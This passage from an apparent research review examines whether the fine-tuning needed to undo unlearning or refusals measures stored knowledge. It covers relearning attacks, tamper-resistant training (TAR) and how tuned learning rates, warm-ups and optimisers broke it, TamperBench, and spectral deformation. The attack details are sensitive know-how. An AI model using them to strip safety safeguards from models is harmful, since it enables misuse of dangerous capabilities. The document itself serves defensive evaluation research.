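Feng and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the fine-tuning may supply the answers after all. They took Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, and fine-tuned it on questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors rose significantly, although it had never seen any information about them. The questions presumably share patterns that help a model spot the right option. WMDP has the same weakness, since always picking the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions. An unlearned model whose accuracy rises from 25% to 46% may therefore have learned only to pick the longest answer.

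They also found that the result depends on how the answers are scored. When they scored unlearned models by which letter (A, B, C or D) was most probable, fine-tuning brought accuracy back to about its original level. When they scored the same models by the probability of each answer's text, fine-tuning often didn't restore accuracy to that level, especially if the models had been unlearned with negative preference optimisation.

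These objections affect some results more than others. Shared patterns would not lead a model to the title "Le Petit Sultan". In the birth-year experiment, the control showed that patterns alone could raise a model's score about six points above guessing. The figures for pretrained knowledge have no such control, because any model good enough to compare has been trained on text about the same events, so they depend on the claim that the facts are independent. But Feng and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which an unlearned model's score on WMDP biology rose from 29.9% to 62.4% after fine-tuning on just five examples of unrelated material, compared with 64.4% for the original model. A score of 62.4% is well above what a model would get by always choosing the longest answer.

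### When slow relearning means damage

A model may also relearn slowly because unlearning has broken it. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) classifies unlearning by whether it is catastrophic and whether it is reversible. Unlearning is catastrophic if performance falls sharply on everything, including material the model should have kept, and reversible if brief fine-tuning restores performance on what the model was meant to forget. Developers want unlearning that is irreversible but not catastrophic, and the researchers found only one case that seemed to qualify.

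A single unlearning request was usually reversible. In the 6-billion-parameter model Yi-6B, one version of gradient ascent (training that raises the error on the facts to forget) lowered accuracy on the unwanted material from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%. Relearning raised it to about 77%. Because the relearning used all of the unwanted material, we can't tell from this experiment alone whether the model recovered the old knowledge or learned it again. Long series of requests often caused a general collapse in performance. Relearning restored everything in some of these cases and almost nothing in others.

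Doshi and Stickland's Zephyr model had lost the ability to predict ordinary text. Its perplexity on web text, a measure of how badly a model predicts, had risen from 7.9 to about 2 billion, or from 3 bits per token to 31. A short period of training on ordinary text restored both this ability and its knowledge of biology. So even a total collapse in behaviour doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

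Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, give figures for separating resistance from damage. They applied the same relearning attacks to several unlearned models and to a control that had never been trained on the forgotten material. The table gives results for a one-billion-parameter model attacked with a mixture of forgotten and other text. The extraction score measures how readily a model reproduces the forgotten answers.

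| Model | Extraction score before relearning | Extraction score after relearning | General ability before relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the material | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.596 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.401 | 0.199 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.742 | 0.561 |
| Pruning | 0.055 | 0.104 | 0.384 |

The control's score hardly changed even though the attack included the forgotten text, so this amount of training teaches very little from scratch. The rise to 0.742 after RMU must therefore come almost entirely from knowledge still in the weights. Pruning, which sets to zero the weights that matter most for the forgotten material, kept the score close to the control's, but it also removed about a third of the model's general ability. Gentler pruning preserved more ability (0.494), but the score rose to 0.201. Some of the pruned model's resistance may therefore come from damage to the model,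 which the extraction scores alone would not reveal.

The same study warns against judging resistance by how far the weights have moved. Random noise can move them a long way and leave a model that recovers nothing because it no longer works. Which weights have changed also matters. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the activity of the input it multiplies, so fine-tuning can't move a weight whose input is inactive on the training text. If unlearning changed only such weights, fine-tuning on other text would leave the change in place, and recovery would seem to take a lot of training. Chen and colleagues note that this protection weakens once the attacker also has some of the forgotten text, because that text activates those inputs again.

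Models that behave the same before the attack can still differ internally. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compared 12 unlearning methods on four models and found that methods with similar forgetting scores could change the weights in very different ways. Some changes were mostly confined to the unwanted topic, some affected neighbouring topics at least as much as the unwanted one, and some disrupted the whole model. Starting from equal scores is still useful. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which uses Deeb and Roger's test, points out that a rise in accuracy is hard to interpret when two models start at different levels, so it compares checkpoints with nearly the same accuracy on the forgotten facts and similar performance on ordinary text.

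The length of unlearning also matters, even after behaviour has stopped changing. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used an artificial language in which each symbol can expand in several interchangeable ways, according to rules at four levels. They pretrained a small model on the full language, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only half of the rules. The model soon stopped producing expansions from the other half. But when one of those expansions appeared in its input, the model still treated it as equivalent to the permitted ones and used it to predict what came next. This ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

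The two changes seem to have different causes. The time needed to suppress the behaviour was inversely proportional to the learning rate, as expected if the gradient pushes steadily against the behaviour. The time needed for the understanding to fade was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate, which fits a slow drift caused by noise in the updates. Halving the learning rate would therefore double the first time and quadruple the second. The researchers saw a similar separation in a model they trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one.

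If ordinary language models work the same way, two of them could give the same outputs even though one had kept its old representations and the other had largely lost them because it had trained for longer. A relearning attack should then need more training to succeed on the second. That would fit Hu and colleagues' finding that recovery was harder after more unlearning.

### Models that never had the knowledge

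The most informative controls are models that lack the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such models by removing documents containing terms connected with biological threats from the pretraining data, about 8% of the total in the strictest version, and training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on the filtered subject. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards the researchers added after pretraining.

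The contrast was sharper when the researchers fine-tuned the models on unrelated Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' scores didn't change, but the protection soon failed in models that had the knowledge and had gone through circuit breaking, a method that disrupts internal activity on harmful topics. Unrelated articles can't teach a model the subject, so any knowledge that returns had been suppressed, not removed. An experimenter without a matched control can use this test as a partial substitute.

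The filtered models lacked the facts but could still use them, since they did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. The filter may also have removed background knowledge that would have made the facts easier to learn, because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much rather than too little. If so, the models would need more fine-tuning to learn the facts.

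Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, came closer to varying only the stored knowledge. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another, which they call the oracle, on English only. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's outputs on both languages until the difference was close to zero. They also trained a new network with random weights to imitate the oracle in the same way. This gave them three models with almost the same behaviour, only one of which had ever learned Korean.

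When the researchers fine-tuned all three on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned much faster than the other two at every learning rate tested. The new network learned at about the same speed as the oracle. The researchers found the same pattern with arithmetic, where the models kept addition and subtraction but lost multiplication and division.

The oracle isn't available in practice, since training one means filtering all the data. So the researchers repeated the experiment by training new networks to imitate models that had gone through ordinary unlearning. The copies were much harder to retrain than the unlearned models, and in some cases nearly as hard as a model that had never seen the material. Training on an unlearned model's outputs copies its behavior but not the knowledge it has suppressed.

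They could also produce intermediate cases. Instead of starting from a random network, they partly overwrote the unlearned model's weights with noise:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × noise

Here α sets how much of the old model's weights to discard and β sets the strength of the noise. They then trained the damaged model to imitate the unlearned one until it had regained at least 95% of its performance on the material to keep, or had gone through the data once. In these small models, a higher α made the unwanted skill slower to relearn, while performance on the rest stayed about the same. For Korean, the relationship between α and relearning speed was roughly linear. The method did less well on Gemma 2 2B, a larger model with ordinary pretraining. It slowed the relearning of WMDP knowledge, but general knowledge fell by an average of 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar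 trade-off. The researchers attributed this to how little training they were able to do for the repair.

### From knowledge to dispositions

Lee and colleagues' experiment is the strongest evidence for the proxy claim. The models behaved almost identically but needed very different amounts of retraining, and the difference came from what their weights contained. The definition of complexity also predicts the direction of the difference. If the weights still hold Korean, a short program may be enough to bring it out, but a program for a model that never learned Korean has to supply the language. The slow learner's long retraining would not prove this by itself, since it gives only a loose upper bound on complexity, but the researchers also knew what each model had trained on.

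For random facts, one can prove that a change is complex. The researchers generated the birth years at random, so a model that has never seen them can't get 83% on 157 questions unless something supplies about 170 bits of information about the answers. Few behaviours allow such a proof, because nobody generates a tendency to refuse, or a goal, at random.

These experiments all concern knowledge, and dispositions may be different. Training must put a fact's content into the model, whereas a disposition may mostly be a matter of how the model uses what it already knows, like Hubinger's pointer to a concept in the world model. O'Brien and colleagues found some evidence of a difference. Filtering facts about biological threats out of the training data made models hard to retrain, but another group's models, trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed, were not consistently harder to retrain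 than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a few documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity or a willingness to attempt harmful requests, which a model can show without any particular knowledge.

This is a hypothesis, and the two sets of models differed in other ways. But if it is right, a model that never had a disposition might acquire it almost as quickly as one that had only suppressed it, so comparing how much training each needed would reveal little about whether the disposition was still in the weights. And if two models differed widely in how much training it took to change their refusals, stored information would be a less likely explanation than it is for Korean or birth years.

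## Measuring cost after tamper-resistant training

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards. Tamper-resistant training tries to increase the amount of fine-tuning this takes. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method, TAR (tampering attack resistance), and reported that it withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Other researchers then broke TAR models' safeguards, in one case in fewer than a hundred steps. Published figures for how much fine-tuning it takes to break TAR therefore differ widely, which makes it a good case for asking what the cost of fine-tuning measures.

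### How TAR works

Tamirisa and colleagues worked with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and mainly tried to stop it from answering WMDP's questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. TAR has two stages. The first adds a safeguard that doesn't have to be durable. For each token in a text on the unwanted topic, training pushes the model's internal activity towards a random vector specific to that token, while training on other text preserves the model's other abilities. The model then scores near chance on questions about the topic, but ordinary fine-tuning soon brings the knowledge back.

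The second stage is the tamper-resistant training itself. It repeats this loop 750 times:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. This is the inner loop. The simulated attacks differ in their data and learning rate, and some train on harmless text before switching to the unwanted topic.
2. At several points along the attack, test the copy on other text about the topic. The outer loss is low if the copy still can't predict this text.
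3. Test the original model on ordinary text. The retain loss rises if the model predicts this text less well, or if its internal activity on the text drifts away from what it was before the second stage.
4. Adjust the original model's weights to lower a weighted sum of the two losses, and discard the copy.

If θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, the training minimises

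λ₁ × (average outer loss at attack(θ)) + λ₂ × (retain loss at θ)

For biology, λ₁ was 4 and λ₂ was 1. Calculating exactly how changing the original weights would alter the result of 64 later steps would take too much computation. TAR instead calculates the gradient at the attacked copy's weights and applies it to the original, as if the attack had only added a fixed amount to each weight.

Tamirisa and colleagues first tried the obvious outer loss, the attacker's own loss with the sign reversed, which trains the model to make the attacker's prediction error as large as possible. The error shot up in the first few steps of the simulated attack but stayed low in the later ones, so an attacker only had to keep training. The researchers had more success with entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its predictions over the possible next tokens. If Llama 3 considers all 128,256 of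 its tokens equally likely, its entropy is at the maximum of about 17 bits, and its prediction error is also about 17 bits per token, whatever the text is. A model can't predict text well while its predictions are that spread out, so high entropy after an attack means the attack has failed. With this outer loss, the attacker's error eventually stayed high through all 64 steps. It is less clear why the reversed loss failed, and the evidence for using entropy is mainly these loss curves.

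The protection lasted beyond the 64 steps of the attacks simulated in training. In one test attack, the prediction error never fell below 7 nats (about 10 bits) in 1,000 steps, whereas a model with an ordinary unlearning method lost its protection in under 20. Simulating longer attacks during training made the protection last longer.

### The first results

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked each model in 24 to 26 ways, usually for 500 steps. The table gives their revised results as percentages of questions answered correctly, where guessing would score 25%. General knowledge is accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, excluding the subjects related to the topic.

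| Topic | Undefended model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack (average) | RMU after attack (average) | General knowledge, undefended | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 64.9 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 46.0 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 42.2 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

On average, TAR kept the attacked models' scores on dangerous knowledge close to chance, but it lowered their general knowledge by 10.6 points. Part of this success came from damage that the attacks did. Tamirisa and colleagues note that when a TAR model still scored low on dangerous knowledge after an attack, its general knowledge was also low. In those cases, the attacker ended up with a model that was worse overall.

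These figures concern a capability. For refusals, which are a disposition, the outer loss rewarded the attacked copy for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer. The benefit was small. After fine-tuning on 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, the TAR model gave in to 63.9% of test attacks, compared with 72.5% for the original. Before this fine-tuning, TAR had already raised the rate from 14.7% to 31.4% and lowered a score for conversational ability from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Because TAR had changed the disposition itself, this comparison can't show what happens to the cost of changing a disposition when the disposition stays the same.

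### Repeating the attacks

The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated three of the original attacks on the published biology model, five times each. They used the original code and changed only the random seed that sets the order of the training examples. The original results were within the range they observed, but for all three attacks the most successful run raised accuracy above 60%, close to the undefended model's score.

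Tamirisa and colleagues later found the cause. Their data-loading software had been overriding their seeds, so their test attacks presented the examples in orders already used during tamper-resistant training. After fixing this, they still found consistent resistance for 500 steps, but the results at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the examples.

Other small changes mattered too. Attacks succeeded more reliably with a standard training program than with the one Tamirisa and colleagues had written. LoRA largely broke the defence, as the original paper had reported. One of the original attacks raised the learning rate over the first 30 steps and then held it constant, with very uneven results. When Qi and colleagues lengthened this warm-up to 100 steps and then let the rate decline, the attack worked every time.

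Qi and colleagues chose a longer warm-up after looking at the loss curves. In the attacks that TAR resisted, the gradients were enormous in the first few steps and the loss jumped. The researchers suspect that these gradients changed the weights so much that the model broke. A longer warm-up keeps the early changes small, and with it the loss fell smoothly to near zero.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) includes the search for a strong attack in its measurement. It tested how well 21 models kept refusing harmful requests under nine kinds of attack. For each pairing of model and attack, it tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's general ability by more than 10%. Without this limit, an attack can seem to succeed by producing a model that agrees to everything but is no longer competent. For example, the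 attack that scored as most harmful on Qwen3-8B when no limit was applied cut the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam benchmark, from 59% to 18%.

At least one attack succeeded against each of the 21 models, and the worst attack on each scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The published TAR model's worst score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy before any attack was only about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from not giving answers in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. The harmfulness score also depends on how specific and convincing an answer is, so TAR's lower score may partly reflect poorer answers rather than firmer refusals. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, it lowered the average harmfulness after malicious attacks from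 0.85 to 0.79 on one and had no effect on the other two.

### How the learning rate changes the reading

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran the same attack at several learning rates against ten earlier defences. The table shows how many steps five 8-billion-parameter Llama models took to reach 60% on WMDP biology questions, averaged over three seeds. ELM, like RMU and gradient difference, is an unlearning method.

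| Learning rate | Undefended | ELM | RMU | Gradient difference | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 93 | 120 | over 510 | over 510 | over 510 |
| 0.000005 | 30 | 33 | 40 | 223 | 126 |
| 0.000008 | 20 | 30 | 33 | 90 | 76 |
| 0.00001 | 20 | 23 | 30 | 70 | 66 |
| 0.00003 | 10 | 20 | 23 | 50 | 66 |

At the lowest learning rate, TAR seems to have made the knowledge almost impossible to recover, while fine-tuning undid ELM in 120 steps. At ten times that rate, fine-tuning undid TAR in 66 steps and ELM in 23. TAR still took about three times as many steps to undo, but the results at the lowest rate had left the size of the gap unknown and possibly enormous.

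The limit of 510 steps comes from the size of the dataset: Rosati and colleagues trained on 1,020 questions, six at a time, and stopped after three passes (1,020 × 3 ÷ 6 = 510). An entry of "over 510" is therefore only a lower bound, and models that share it can differ greatly. After 510 steps at the lowest rate, the RMU model had reached 55.8%, close to the target, while TAR had only moved from 29.0% to 30.7%.

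Even TAR's result may show little more than that the run was too short. With this kind of optimiser, how far the weights can move depends roughly on the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. For TAR, this product is nearly the same at the three middle rates: 126 × 5 = 630, 76 × 8 = 608 and 66 × 10 = 660, in millionths. If the pattern held at the lowest rate, the model would need between 600 and 660 steps. The estimate is rough, since the learning rate changes during a run and the pattern breaks down at the highest rate, but it shows how an arbitrary stopping point could make a change that takes many steps look impossible.

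The undefended model, which had never unlearned anything, scored only 48.2% on the test questions before the attack, so it too had to improve to reach the 60% target. Each step count therefore includes some ordinary learning, perhaps of the question format or of facts that several questions share. At the lowest rate, the attack took 120 steps on the ELM model and 93 on the undefended model, so ELM's unlearning added only 27 steps.

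The learning rate can also change which defence looks stronger. Gradient difference took longer to undo than TAR at a rate of 0.000005, but less time at 0.00003. The comparison at the lower rate is shaky because the three runs behind the figure of 223 varied widely. A model also may not have trained at the stated rate. Rosati and colleagues' general settings include a warm-up over the first 10% of steps, which would be 51 steps here, so a model whose defence was undone after 23 steps would never have trained at the full rate.

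The effect is even larger for refusals. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful questions and answers until a classifier labeled more than 60% of their responses harmful.

| Learning rate | Undefended | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 293 | over 2,597 |
| 0.000005 | 96 | 103 |
| 0.000008 | 76 | 76 |
| 0.00001 | 63 | 76 |
| 0.00003 | 40 | 46 |

Someone who tested only the lowest rate would report that removing refusal took at least 8.8 times as much fine-tuning after TAR. At the other rates, the difference is between nothing and about a fifth. The figure for the lowest rate also depends on the target. After 2,597 steps, the classifier judged 58.1% of the TAR model's responses harmful, so a target of 58% would have given a finite figure rather than a lower bound.

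The choice of optimiser can matter as much as the learning rate. The figures above come from AdamW, a standard choice. With Sophia, an optimiser that takes account of how sharply the loss curves, the TAR model reached the 60% target for biology in 86 steps at a learning rate of 0.000005, compared with 126 for AdamW. With Muon, the TAR model stayed at about 30% in every setting tested, although the undefended model also trained slowly. With AdaHessian, every attack on the TAR model ruined its ability to predict ordinary text. An evaluator who chose Muon or AdaHessian would have concluded that TAR works.

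### What TAR changed

TAR's objective doesn't reward a more complex disposition, such as one to refuse in more situations or on subtler grounds. Its outer loss depends only on what the model does after an attack, and its retain loss discourages changes on ordinary text. The training shapes how the weights will respond to future gradients, which isn't part of what the model tends to do across situations.

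Three findings support this reading. The first comes from a version that Tamirisa and colleagues trained without the initial safeguard. It answered 47.3% of the biology questions correctly before the attacks but only 35.5% afterwards. Most of these attacks trained the model on biology, which should not make it forget biology, so the hardening must have made further training destructive.

The resistance also depended on which attacks the training simulated. An early version of TAR was weak against attacks that combined harmless text with text on the unwanted topic. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a simulated attack of this type to the training, average accuracy after such attacks fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. If the model's disposition had become harder to remove because it was more complex, it should have become harder to remove with attacks in general, not mainly with those similar to the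 simulated ones.

Finally, Rosati and colleagues looked for signs of hardening in the weights by comparing singular values, which measure how strongly a weight matrix can stretch its input. Models trained with earlier defences, including TAR, had singular values close to the undefended model's. Their own method, spectral deformation, differs because it deliberately enlarges some of them. They suggest that the earlier defences make the loss nearly flat in the directions an attacker needs to move, so small steps achieve little. Larger steps would help, but too high a learning rate would make training unstable because the loss is steep in other directions. This would explain why so much of the protection disappears at moderate learning rates. This account differs from Qi and colleagues' exploding gradients, though both may be true of different stages of an attack. In either case, the extra cost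 comes from the path training has to take, not from the content of the behaviour.

A defender of the proxy claim could argue, however, that TAR changed the content too, since an objective doesn't determine everything that training does. TAR may have destroyed some knowledge, and part of the extra fine-tuning would then go into reteaching it. The fall in general knowledge and the gap that remains when the attacker uses a good learning rate both make this plausible. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the TAR model needed 396 biology questions (66 × 6) to reach the target, while the undefended model needed 120.

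Fine-tuning on unrelated text can check for this, as it did for unlearned models. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on the text that Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen to preserve its other abilities, it largely regained its accuracy on biology, so most of the knowledge was still there. However, that text may have included some relevant passages, because Tamirisa and colleagues had used another language model to sort their texts by topic. Deeb and Roger's test with independent facts would be cleaner and would also give an estimate of how much knowledge had been removed.

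Another possibility is that TAR added machinery, such as extra conditions under which the model refuses or fails to answer. There is some sign of this in the first published biology model, which scored near chance in the usual test but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in a chat format. Tamirisa and colleagues traced the weakness to material on the unwanted topic in their retain data and released a second version, which no longer had the weakness but had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions. A broader refusal isn't necessarily more complex, though, since "refuse anything about biology" is a shorter rule than "refuse biology that would help someone build a weapon".

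An experimenter could test whether the cost comes from the behaviour or from the arrangement of the weights by training the undefended model to imitate the TAR model's outputs on a wide range of prompts, and then attacking the imitation. If the extra cost came from new conditions for refusing, the imitation should have learned them along with the behaviour, and changing it should cost about as much as changing the TAR model. If the cost came from how TAR had arranged the weights, it should mostly disappear. Starting from the undefended model matters because a new network would also lack the hidden biology knowledge, and might be slow to retrain for that reason.

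### Stating the budget and the search

A defence that works against a weak attack can fail against a stronger one. Hossain and colleagues tested two defences, Booster and a version of TAR, against a weak attack and a strong one. The weak attack had at most 64 steps, and 2% of its data was harmful. On Qwen3-8B, Booster with tuned settings lowered the harmfulness score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the strong attack, no setting of either defence kept the score below 0.82 on any of the three models.

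An attacker who tries 40 combinations of settings uses 40 times as much computing as one who tries a single combination, which may matter to a developer who wants to deter casual misuse. But the search adds only about 5.3 bits (log₂ 40) to the length of a program that repeats the successful run, because the program only has to specify which combination worked. Picking the best of five random seeds adds about 2.3 bits. An upper bound on complexity should therefore come from the least demanding attack that anyone has found. The original TAR results average over attacks, which mixes that attack with others that failed for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. The least demanding attack may not involve fine-tuning, since Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, got harmful answers from hardened models without it.

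Qi and colleagues compare the problem to certifying a safe. A TL-15 rating means that the safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that it can't be opened. A fine-tuning cost should likewise be reported with the conditions under which it was measured. In Rosati and colleagues' biology test, for example, the TAR model took 66 steps of six questions each to reach 60%, with AdamW and the best of five learning rates, while the undefended model took 10 steps under the same conditions.

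## Raising the cost while the model computes the same function

TAR changed what its models did as well as how they responded to fine-tuning, so the extra fine-tuning steps might reflect a more complex disposition. A function-preserving change alters the weights but none of the outputs, so if the model's refusals then take more fine-tuning to remove, a more complex disposition can't be the reason.

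The complexity of removing the refusals, given the weights, hardly changes either. If a program turns the original model into one that complies, a program for the altered model can reverse the alteration and then run the original program, so it is longer only by the instructions for the reversal. Likewise, a program for the original model can apply the alteration and then run the program for the altered model. The added instructions take few bits for an alteration as simple as "multiply these weights by 100 and divide those by 100".

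### How curvature limits the learning rate

A gradient step uses the slope of the loss at the current weights. Curvature measures how quickly that slope changes as the weights move. Where curvature is high, the slope changes over a short distance, so a long step overshoots.

Take a single weight w with loss (c/2)w², which has its minimum at w = 0 and a curvature of c everywhere. The slope is cw, so one step at learning rate η gives

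new w = w − ηcw = (1 − ηc)w

A learning rate of 1/c reaches the minimum in one step. At rates between 1/c and 2/c, each step overshoots the minimum but ends closer to it. Above 2/c, each step ends farther away, so training diverges.

A language model's loss has high curvature in some directions in weight space and low curvature in others. Plain gradient descent uses one learning rate for all directions. That rate must be low enough for the direction with the highest curvature, which makes progress slow in the low-curvature ones. A behaviour that depends only on low-curvature directions can therefore take a long time to change because of high curvature in other directions.

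Rosati and colleagues, who tested TAR at several learning rates, base a defence on this limit. They start from standard results that relate the number of training steps to L, roughly the highest curvature that training can meet. For a bowl-shaped loss, the best general method that uses only gradients is guaranteed to get close to the minimum within a number of steps that grows with the square root of L. Multiplying L by 10,000 therefore multiplies that number by 100, if the distance to the minimum stays the same. However, this is an upper bound for the worst case, and a particular model may need fewer steps. Showing that a function-preserving change slows training requires an experiment or a model small enough to work out by hand.

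### A model with four weights

Consider a model with two independent outputs, each the product of two weights:

output A = a₁ × a₂  and  output B = b₁ × b₂

All four weights equal 1, so both outputs equal 1. Someone fine-tunes the model towards slightly different targets, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors of A and B.

If A's error is e, the slope for a₁ is e × a₂ and the slope for a₂ is e × a₁. One step of plain gradient descent therefore moves a₁ by −ηea₂ and a₂ by −ηea₁. For small changes, this moves their product by −ηe(a₁² + a₂²), so

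new error ≈ (1 − η(a₁² + a₂²)) × old error

and the same formula holds for B. With all weights at 1, the sum of squares is 2. A learning rate of 0.25 multiplies each error by 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. Six steps leave 1.6% of the error and seven leave 0.8%, so cutting it to 1% takes seven steps.

If we now change a₁ to 100 and a₂ to 0.01, their product is still 1 and B's weights are unchanged, so the model computes the same function. But the sum of squares for A is now about 10,000, and a rate of 0.25 would multiply A's error by about −2,499 at every step, so even a tiny error would soon become huge. To prevent this, the rate has to stay below 2/10,000 = 0.0002.

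At a rate of 0.0001, A's error almost vanishes in one step, but B's error shrinks by a factor of only 1 − 0.0001 × 2 = 0.9998. The number of steps needed to cut it to 1% is

ln(0.01) ÷ ln(0.9998) ≈ 4.605 ÷ 0.0002 ≈ 23,000

Changing B now takes about 3,300 times as many steps, although B and its weights are the same. Even at a rate just under the limit, it would take about 11,500 steps.

| Version | Weights for A | Weights for B | Learning rate | Steps to change A | Steps to change B |
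|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.25 | 7 | 7 |
| A rescaled | 100 and 0.01 | 1 and 1 | 0.0001 | 1 | about 23,000 |
| B rescaled | 1 and 1 | 100 and 0.01 | 0.0001 | about 23,000 | 1 |
| Both rescaled | 100 and 0.01 | 100 and 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |

All four versions compute the same function. If slower fine-tuning meant greater complexity, B would be far more complex than A when A is rescaled and far less complex when B is rescaled. The last row shows that the slowdown comes from a difference in imbalance between the two pairs, not from large weights as such. A lower learning rate fully compensates when both pairs have the same imbalance, but no single rate suits both outputs when only one pair has it.

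The size of the effect depends on the measure. The number of steps, the computing time and the number of fresh examples each rise more than three thousandfold, but specifying the larger step count adds only about 12 bits to a program that reproduces the run.

The number of steps also depends on the optimiser. Adam, for example, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, however large the gradient is. After A is rescaled, each step changes A by about 100 times the learning rate and B by twice the learning rate. To keep the changes in A as small as before, the experimenter must lower the rate about fiftyfold, so B would take about 50 times as many steps, not thousands.

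### The same objection to flatness

Researchers had already used this kind of rescaling to challenge another proxy. Many had suspected that a network does better on new data if training ends at a flat minimum, where curvature is low, than at a sharp one. One argument for this is that weights at a flat minimum have a shorter description length, because they can be rounded to fewer digits with little harm.

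In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) studied networks whose units pass on positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. In such a network, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number α and dividing the next layer's by α changes the curvature but not the function. They proved that any minimum with some curvature can be made arbitrarily sharp this way. The better of two networks can therefore be made the sharper one without changing what either computes.

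Dinh and colleagues concluded that we can learn little about a function from flatness unless we also specify how the weights encode it. They didn't deny that, among the minima ordinary training finds, flatter ones tend to generalize better. Likewise, the amount of fine-tuning needed to remove a disposition might track its complexity in ordinary models and fail to do so only in models that somebody has rescaled.

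Some evidence suggests that training doesn't produce extreme cases by itself. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) also finds that sharpness can be arbitrarily high if one weight matrix is small enough, but that training steers these networks towards flat minima. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) tried to reach extreme versions of a small digit-recognising network by gradient descent. They rewarded either high curvature or distance from the original weights, and penalised any change in the outputs. They tried 29 settings of the balance between reward and penalty, at three learning rates, and no run got far while keeping the function intact. A simple rescaling of the weights can get far without changing the function at all.

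### Spectral deformation

Dinh and colleagues' rescaling doesn't carry over directly to most language models, because their units don't respond in proportion to their inputs. Spectral deformation, the method of Rosati and colleagues, solves this by adding layers. It takes a weight matrix W and multiplies its largest singular values by α, so that the enlarged matrix W′ stretches some directions of its input far more than before. Right after W′ comes a new layer C that shrinks the same directions by the same factor. Nothing happens to the signal between the two, so

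C × W′ = W

and every input gives the same output as before, apart from rounding errors. W′ and C play the parts of 100 and 0.01 in the small model. A slight change to C now has a large effect, because the signal that reaches it is so much stronger. Rosati and colleagues prove that the loss's highest curvature is at least as large as the top singular value of a suitable weight matrix, multiplied by factors that depend on the data and the neighbouring layers. Unless those factors are close to zero, raising the singular value raises the curvature without limit.

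The method needs no training data and takes under 15 seconds for ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B. In most of their tests on language models, Rosati and colleagues enlarged 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. They tested the modified models on five benchmarks, using multipliers of a thousand, a hundred thousand and a billion. No score changed by more than one point, and perplexity on ordinary text changed by at most 0.02.

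Deformation with a large enough multiplier stopped fine-tuning at every learning rate tested. For Llama, the researchers used the same five rates as in their tests of TAR, which cover the usable range for ordinary Llama models. Below that range, training was too slow to reach the target, and above it, training diverged. Before deformation, a Llama model that had unlearned biology took between 26 and 120 steps to recover it. After deformation with a multiplier of 2,500 or more, every run diverged at every rate. Stopping fine-tuning on harmful questions and answers required a larger multiplier. Some runs still succeeded at 10,000, but none did at a million. On GPT-OSS-20B with LoRA, a multiplier of 1,000 did not prevent the change, but 10,000 made every run diverge at all three rates tested.

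*Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, an earlier paper on the method by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, describes it as a lock on training for any later task. This makes it harder still to attribute the added difficulty of fine-tuning to a disposition's complexity, because the deformation does not depend on refusals, biology or any other content, yet it obstructs fine-tuning on all of them.

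### Divergence and slow learning

A run that diverges shows only that its learning rate failed, not that the behaviour takes a lot of training to change. In the four-weight model with A rescaled, a learning rate of 0.25 makes the error in A diverge. A rate of 0.0001 changes B slowly but steadily, so only that run measures how much training the change takes.

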